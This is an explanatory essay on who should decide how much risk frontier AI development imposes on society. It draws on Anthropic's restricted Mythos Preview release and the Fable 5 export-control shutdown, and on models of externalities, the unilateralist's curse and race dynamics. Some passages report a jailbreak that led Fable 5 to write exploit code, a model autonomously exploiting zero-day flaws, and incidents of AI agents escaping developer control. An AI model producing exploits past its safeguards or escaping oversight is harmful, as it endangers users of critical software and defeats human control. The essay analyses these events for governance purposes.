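# Who decides how much risk AI development may impose on society

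## One risk, many parties, and who decides today

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide what to train, what to test for, and when and to whom to release their models. If one of these models helps criminals break into a hospital network, or some day causes a much larger disaster, most of the people who suffer will have had no part in those decisions. Who should decide how much of this risk society accepts is an open question. The parties who might decide disagree about how likely the harms are and how much risk AI's potential benefits justify.

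### The Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic, an AI developer, faced a choice of this kind in early 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed signs of unusual ability during training, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Staff began using the model on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

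On 7 April the company announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to a programme for defenders instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic made the risk estimate. Its specialists ran most of the tests, and the company incorporated results from tests run by outside groups, including government organisations, into its own assessment. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision on how the model changed the company's existing analysis of catastrophic risk. The conclusion was that such risks "remain low". Anthropic was fairly frank about the uncertainty of this conclusion. It acknowledged that the model had become too capable for many of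 the tests that give objective scores, so more of the assessment relied on subjective judgement, and that it had discovered late in the process that it had been at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

Anthropic also judged what level of risk was acceptable. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic used its own discretion in judging that a general release was too dangerous but that release to some fifty organisations was not.

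The partners knew about the model well before the public did, and many had been using it for several weeks by 7 April. The public first heard of it by accident, about two weeks before the announcement, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic told Platformer (whose author discloses that his fiancé works at the company) that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch. These included staff at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Platformer gives no dates for the briefings.

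The people who would have borne the harm include those who rely on the software Anthropic itself pointed to, which runs banks, medical records, logistics and power grids. A patient whose hospital keeps its records on Linux would have carried part of the risk of a general release, and still carries part of the risk that somebody steals the model, but nobody consulted that patient about either risk.

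Critics drew a harsher picture than the documents support. Julie Guirado, who directs the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that no independent body had evaluated the model, that no regulator had notice in advance, and that Anthropic decided alone. The first claim is false if Anthropic's system card is accurate about outside testers. The second is harder to judge. CISA and CAISI were apparently told before the launch, but neither licenses AI models, and Anthropic does not say the briefings came before 24 February, when staff were already using the model. The third is correct for the April decision, since testers supplied findings and officials received briefings, but none of them had a vote.

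The government's influence grew after that. At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the government, the company gave access to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

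### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk here means the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, and gives it priority over the broader one in ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under the broader definition, a late product launch is also a risk, and a company can weigh it against danger to strangers in the same assessment. Severity also needs a minimum threshold, and Anthropic's system card contains two. In its voluntary policy, "catastrophic" means things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas its framework for legal compliance counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion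 dollars of damage.

Risk managers separate risk analysis from risk evaluation. In risk analysis, they estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In risk evaluation, they decide whether that much risk is acceptable. This requires both the risk estimate and a risk tolerance, which is how much risk a person or body will accept for a given benefit. Evidence can improve the estimate, but testing a model cannot produce a tolerance because that is a value judgement.

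Suppose Ada and Bram both put the chance that a new model leads to disaster at 1%, and both want the medical advances it would otherwise bring. Ada thinks the disaster would be 49 times as bad as the advances would be good. Bram thinks 999 times. Write *p* for the chance of disaster and *k* for this ratio. If each of them goes ahead whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, the condition is (1 − *p*) > *pk*, or *p* < 1/(1 + *k*). Ada's limit comes out at 2% and Bram's at 0.1%. She would proceed, he would stop, and more testing will not help them, because they already agree about the facts. (Nobody is obliged to reason by expected values. Someone who refuses to put strangers at any risk without their agreement has a tolerance too, namely zero.)

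Chen and Dara, by contrast, would both accept up to a 0.5% chance of disaster, but Chen estimates the chance at 0.1% and Dara at 3%. They also disagree about whether to accept the risk, but a good enough experiment could resolve their disagreement.

From outside, the two quarrels are hard to tell apart, as a real case from June 2026 shows. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the new version for trusted partners, but with much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government used export-control powers to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complied by shutting the models down for everyone. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable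 way to check its users' nationality in real time.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. In the later post, Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This part of its objection was an estimate of the risk, that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they lacked. Another part concerned how much risk to tolerate. The company argued that no developer can currently rule out jailbreaks, so a narrow one should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

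The officials' letter gave no details, so outsiders cannot know whether they thought the jailbreak more dangerous than Anthropic did or were willing to accept less danger. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This would suggest a difference in tolerance, but it is the company's paraphrase, and the researchers may not have spoken for whoever was behind the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The settlement burdened ordinary programmers, because the filter also blocks more of their harmless requests.

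Vague wording makes the confusion worse. The system card grades risks as "very low but not negligible" or "low (with substantial uncertainty)", without giving numbers. Ada and Bram could each read those words and conclude that the risk is safely under their own limit.

### Deep uncertainty, risk imposition and legitimacy

Ada and Bram at least agreed on a 1% probability. With advanced AI, informed people often cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible, a condition called deep uncertainty. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two scenarios to Platformer for the world after Mythos. In the optimistic one, AI has moved one step past human skill, and there is a huge but finite pool of flaws to find and fix. In the pessimistic one, every new model opens up classes of flaw that nobody had imagined. The scenarios differ about what can happen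 at all, so averaging two percentages cannot settle the disagreement. The value of giving defenders a head start depends heavily on which scenario is closer to the truth.

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a possible harm by one's own choice. People do it whenever they drive a car, and it requires neither bad intent nor actual harm. Building Mythos Preview imposed a risk, and once the model existed, every option Anthropic had would change the risk to others. Releasing it would have imposed a risk, but holding it back also carried risk. Stamos guessed that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would match the leading models at finding bugs within about six months, and defenders outside the programme would spend those months without the tool.

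A decision is legitimate when who made it and how they made it give people who dislike the result good reason to accept it. A correct decision can still lack legitimacy. Anthropic's restraint in April looks sensible given what it knew, but an outsider can still ask who authorised the company to choose. The company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to make sure that, from the perspective of the world at large, the benefits of its models exceed their costs, but it does the weighing itself. In June, when the government was deciding, Anthropic argued that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, though no such process had governed its own choice in April.

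### What each party can decide or block

Developers still make most decisions about AI risk. Each can train a model, use it internally and release it on its own judgement, so the company with the most optimistic view of the danger may set the level of risk for everyone (philosophers call this tendency the unilateralist's curse). US states have begun to impose duties on developers. *United States*, an overview of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists a Californian law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits start in Illinois in 2028. As Tam describes them, these laws make companies disclose, report and submit to audits, but do not require them to get permission first.

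At the federal level, the White House and six companies have a voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies have asked for tighter rules, citing their own recent pauses.

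Employees can object, resign and go public, which sometimes works. The Trump administration changed several of its AI policies after an Anthropic engineer quit with a public warning, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). But legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy, and Connecticut is the state whose law focuses on it. A Responsible Scaling Officer has authority over a risk assessment, but the role exists because the company chose to create it.

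Investors influence decisions mainly through what a company needs from them. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May funding round and was preparing to sell shares to the public when the June order came. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that open hostility with Washington could have hindered the sale. This is a reporter's plausible inference, and it means that needing investors' money can push a company to do what the government wants as well as to move faster.

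The US government can stop a release, as it did in June, although its stated policy favours voluntary arrangements. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later officials used export controls to take two models off the market. Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, but he could not refuse the export-control order.

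The US government has little capacity to make its own estimates. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

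Britain has the better-funded testers but less secure access to the models. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. According to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked US developers not to share models with the institute before release, but had reversed that request by 11 October. Britain's pre-release access therefore depended on American consent as well as the companies' goodwill.

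American voters have a slow and indirect route through Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so a binding AI law that Trump opposes would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for it. People in other countries run the same operating systems and browsers but have no vote. They were the people the June order singled out to be cut off, and they can act only through their governments, which are in roughly Britain's position or a weaker one. Future people cannot vote, sue, buy shares or resign in protest, so their interests count only as far as people alive today choose to consider them.

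To turn these scattered powers into one collective decision, the parties would have to:

1. settle who has a say;
2. find out how much risk those people accept, and in return for what;
3. combine their conflicting estimates and tolerances into one judgement;
4. derive a limit from it, such as a risk threshold (a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which an activity must stop or change);
5. enforce the limit, including on developers and countries that would have chosen a looser one.

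## Why separate decisions add up to too much risk

Developers each make most of their own decisions about training and release. Even when they decide carefully, their separate decisions tend to add up to more risk than they would choose together. One reason is that most of the harm falls on people outside the company that decides. Another is that when several companies can each take a dangerous step, the most optimistic one takes it and exposes everyone to the risk. A company that expects its rivals to hurry also has a reason to hurry. These mechanisms can operate at the same time, but distinguishing them is useful because they respond to different remedies.

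### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A disaster would do 10,000 units of harm. The release would bring society 200 units of benefit, of which the developer collects 50 as profit. If the disaster happens, the developer bears 1% of the harm, or 100 units, through lost business and damages, and everyone else bears the other 9,900.

Let *p* be the chance of disaster. Society as a whole gains from the release if 200 > 10,000*p*, so its break-even probability is 2%. The developer gains if 50 > 100*p*, so its break-even probability is 50%. Anywhere between 2% and 50%, the developer profits from a release that leaves society worse off. At 10%, for instance, the developer expects to come out 40 ahead and society expects to come out 800 behind. The developer does not have to be reckless or misinformed for this to happen, and it may agree with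 everyone else about *p*. (The sums count the benefits as arriving even if disaster follows. If a disaster wipes them out, the two limits become 1.96% and 33%, and the gap remains.)

Economists call a cost that a decision-maker imposes on others an externality. Here, the developer collects 25% of the benefit and bears 1% of the harm, so its risk limit is 25 times society's. If it bore all of the harm but collected only a quarter of the benefit, its limit would be 0.5%, and it would refuse some releases that society ought to want. To bring its limit to society's 2%, a liability rule would have to charge it for a quarter of the harm.

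But courts can only collect what a company has. Even Anthropic could not cover a quarter of the cost of the kind of catastrophe its own policy describes.

Nobody knows how much of the harm from a frontier model falls on its developer, but there are reasons to think the share is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a stranger without her consent, she suffers the psychological and social harm.

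Other dangerous industries have partly solved this problem. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug companies compete hard to reach the market first but rarely do so by lowering safety standards. Regulators require extensive tests before a sale, injured patients can sue, doctors prefer medicines with a good record, and insurers add pressure. Each of these makes the company bear more of the harm it might cause. AI developers faced little of this pressure in 2025, and customers struggled to judge how safe a model was. The American state laws introduced since then still let a developer go ahead without permission.

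### The most optimistic judge decides

Too much risk can result even if every developer cares only about the common good, so that the externality disappears. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave a simple model of it.

In the model, *n* agents are each able to take some action, and one of them is enough to make it happen. The action has a true value *V* to the world, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the agent acts if its estimate is positive. Suppose that *V* is in fact negative. An agent then goes wrong only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Call the probability of this *p*. The agent holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *n* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability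 that at least one of them takes the harmful action is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving the release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would be only 0.9%. The developers are equally likely to err in both cases, but letting any one of them decide alone makes a release nearly fifty times as likely.

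When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate of an action's value determines whether someone acts, so the group can take too much risk even if no agent is biased towards action. As more people independently estimate something, the average of their estimates tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate tends to rise further above it. If errors are normally distributed and an action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent would act 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half.

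Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In a case closer to AI, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s and published it. Perhaps four governments already knew the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that this harm outweighed the risk of helping countries that wanted the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

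Giving every party a veto creates an equally large error in the opposite direction. Suppose that releasing a model would be good for the world and that each of five governments has a 90% chance of approving it. If all five must agree, the release goes ahead only 59% of the time, compared with 99% under majority rule. The curse is an argument against letting any one party decide alone, whether to act or to block.

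Strictly, the model covers only parties who share the same values and differ in their estimates. Ada and Bram do not fit it, because they agreed on a 1% chance of disaster but had limits of 2% and 0.1%, so there is no single true value for them to misjudge. The practical result is still similar. If each of them can release the AI model alone, Ada will, and Bram has to live with her risk tolerance instead of his own. Better evidence would reduce the curse, but it would not help Bram, because he and Ada already agree on the probability of disaster.

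### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for situations where any one party can act or block alone. Someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act or block alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the parties to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, since their estimates may then converge. But they may not know who the others are, the information may be dangerous to share, and people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. AI developers also have trade secrets to protect.

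The second way is for each party to correct its own estimate. An experienced bidder at an auction knows that the winner is usually the person who overestimated the item most, and bids lower to allow for it. A developer can reason the same way, because its approval makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against the release. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a developer's estimate should be before it acts, assuming that both the true values and the errors in the estimates follow a standard normal distribution. A developer on its own should act on any estimate above zero. With two developers, the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1, or one standard deviation.

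The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which the authors summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any procedure for deciding will work. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because tall people are no more likely than others to be the optimists. The authors prefer rules that people might accept, such as following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote. If no vote is possible, each party can imagine one and act only if it expects the majority would approve.

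Scientists have made a collective decision about research risk at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have built the dangerous technology but chose not to because they thought it a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would have the same flaw. A researcher who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build probably does not run a company that builds it, so even a fair vote among the companies would lean towards going ahead.

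### Objections to the curse

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often limit the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even though competitors may have rejected it, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. In his view, the curse matters most where there is a small chance of extreme harm, where regulation is weak, or where the technology is new, and he says future AI meets all three conditions. Ten years later, the United States still requires nothing like a drug trial before a frontier developer releases a model, so Armstrong's reply mostly strengthens the case for worrying about the curse in AI development.

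*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on a rationalist discussion forum, claims that the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs in most areas of life. It lists people who defied those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that society already punishes dissent so heavily that a principle of conformity would only slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour their principle, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that when people were more deferential, the curse may have brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level.

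The objection is fair for most actions, but it applies poorly to those that could cause a catastrophe. A record of actions with limited downsides is little guide to actions where one failure can outweigh every success, and no record can include a mistake that nobody survived. Commenters on the post add that earlier inventors mostly invented things that others would soon have invented anyway, whereas some new technologies may have irreversible effects. One of the post's own heroes, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, is also an awkward example because he became famous for his restraint in treating a missile alarm as false.

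A subtler objection is that only naive agents suffer from the curse. Suppose that a release is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and that each of five developers runs a test that gives the right answer 75% of the time. If one developer gets a favourable result, its decision matters only if the other four hold back. If those four are following their own tests, their results must all be unfavourable. With four unfavourable results and one favourable one, the odds are 27 to 1 that the release is harmful, so a rational developer would hold back too.

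But the other developers can reason in the same way. If all of them hold back whatever their tests show, none can learn anything from seeing the others hold back, and each has reason to trust its own test again. The stable solution is for a developer with a favourable result to release only some of the time. With fifteen developers, and if all mistakes are equally bad, it should release with a probability of about 15%. A harmful release then happens 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own test. A majority vote would get it wrong less than 2% of the time. The stable solution also requires every developer to know how many others there are and to trust them to make the same calculation.

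The formula also assumes that the parties make independent errors. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and run similar tests, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If all five always judged alike, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% whether release required one approval or a majority. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance would be about 25% when one approval is enough and 5% under majority rule. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting less effective against it, because a majority can share the same mistake.

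### Open weights and closed models

The curse is worst when one party can do something that nobody can undo. An open-weight release comes close to this, because once other people have downloaded the files that make up the model, the developer cannot take them back or add a missing safeguard to every copy. One company's judgement then decides the outcome for everyone, including companies that decided against releasing a similar model of their own.

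If five developers face this choice once, each with a 10% chance of wrongly approving, the figure is the 41% from before. If a new generation of models poses the same choice three times, the chance of at least one harmful release rises to 79%. (A company that waits can still change its mind later, so errors of caution do not accumulate in the same way, though people lose the benefits in the meantime.)

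A company that keeps its model on its own servers leaves others a chance to respond. When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could take the model offline for everyone. It could not have done so if people had already downloaded the weights. Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to persist in a milder form when actions are reversible, because the parties waste effort undoing each other's decisions and some harm may occur before anyone notices the problem.

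However, closed development is only partly reversible, because someone could steal the model's weights. The thief would then have the same access as if the company had released them openly. A company therefore exposes others to this risk when it trains a model, even before it releases anything.

### Race dynamics

The third mechanism is competitive pressure, and it can operate even when everyone agrees about the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small model of it in which several teams race to develop the first truly powerful AI. Its ingredients are:

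- **Capability.** Each of *n* teams has a skill level, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill decides the race. If μ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
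- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information.** The teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nothing about capabilities and all choose the same *s*, a team that lowers its *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*).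 The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams cut more corners. In the other, every team knows the capabilities of all the others, and the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team, so a close race is more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster in four settings, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

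| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually increase the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak team that cuts corners will win. Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill always reduce the risk. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own.

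These percentages illustrate the direction of effects and are not forecasts. Some are zero because the model allows a team to make its AI completely safe, which no AI developer can do. The model also assumes that there is one race with one winner, that all teams dislike each other equally, and that each team chooses its precautions once, without seeing the others' choices. The authors acknowledge several of these simplifications. The model leaves out people outside the race, so even the outcome the teams prefer could be bad for everyone else.

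A race to develop AI can also hurt the companies in it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competing companies could keep cutting their investment in safety until winning is barely worthwhile, even with all the advantages of being first. Companies in a race may therefore all want a rule that binds them equally, unlike a company that creates an externality, which profits at strangers' expense and does not want a rule that stops it.

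In newer models, firms can watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type they mainly study. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or hold back so that safety can keep up, which is called pacing. If it is high, the firms can sustain pacing but not all-out racing.

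Two firms that care only about profit can therefore restrain each other, which is a more hopeful result than the 2013 model's. But the firms in this model consider only their own losses from a disaster, so both can still choose to race when the risk is one that society would find intolerable.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger, because each team chooses only once and learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. Real developers choose repeatedly and can respond when a rival speeds up, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether mutual restraint would last. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. When the risk is high relative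 to profits, firms in its model would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, but if they cannot monitor each other well, each waits for the other to give up first.

Governments may feel the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a conjecture about a future race between states, but the officials would be reasoning like a team with high enmity.

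### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer changing its rules because of its rivals. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

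Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the excess risk to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

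The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix keeps a conditional form of restraint. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can already make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Firms behave roughly this way in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader may pause until its rival catches up. The appendix does not promise a delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race against careless rivals.

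Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's old pledge already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy started with strict safeguards and allowed the company to relax them if others did not keep up. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

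Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will use it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

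In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. The company had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but the company could not tell from those tests whether the danger was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. A company with no rivals would still face ambiguous tests, but it could wait until the safeguards became possible.

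A company's account of why it dropped a costly promise is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that only wanted to sell more would say the same. The better evidence is that a developer that had made safety central to its public identity decided it could no longer promise to stop alone. The developer also relies on the idea of marginal risk, which holds that one developer adds little to a danger its rivals have already created. Every developer in a race can make this argument at the same time.

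Competition does not rule out every pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer, around the time of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. Some people in the industry credited an open letter, signed by leaders of both companies, that asked the government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. A short pause after an alarming incident puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than an open-ended promise to stop while its rivals continue. Companies still have an incentive not to make that promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has the appendix on competitors.

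### Telling the mechanisms apart

To find out which mechanism is driving a decision, one can ask whether the developer would still go ahead if one circumstance changed. If it would stop once it had to pay for the harm, the problem is the externality. If it would stop after learning that most other well-informed judges had decided against the release, the problem is the unilateralist's curse. If it would stop once it were certain that its rivals would stop too, it is in a race. By Anthropic's own account, its policy change in February is an example of a race. A company that releases open weights because it thinks everyone else exaggerates the danger is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

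A remedy for one of these problems does not work well on the others. In the first example, five developers who each bear 1% of the harm would vote unanimously for release even at a 10% chance of disaster, because each expects to profit. Liability does little to restrain a developer that thinks disaster is very unlikely. If it must pay a quarter of the 10,000 but puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, it expects to lose 2.5 and gain 50. An agreement to slow down would end a race, but the companies would choose the pace that suited them, which might not be the pace their customers and the public want.

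In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of AI labs' speed comes from competing to finish first and how much comes from each lab counting only its own share of the danger its speed creates. He models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

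Gan finds that removing the contest for first place, while leaving the externality alone, closes more than 90% of this gap. The contest's share depends on which of the two he removes first, and it averages 65% over both orders. If the racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. He also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule.

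These shares are tentative, because the 75% comes from another group's scenario and Gan calls his own figures illustrative. He assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that result. He also assumes that the labs agree about the danger. If real labs hurry partly because they underestimate it, his model would treat the effect of their optimism as an effect of competition. The externality is probably also larger than in his figures, because he counts only the labs' losses.

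Gan's model shows how a policy can weaken one mechanism that creates risk while strengthening another. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others. The race would end, and the labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish reaches foreign rivals. Even in the ideal case, whichever lab first made a dangerous discovery would publish it on its own judgement, and nobody could recall it.

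## Who is entitled to a say in a risk imposed on everyone

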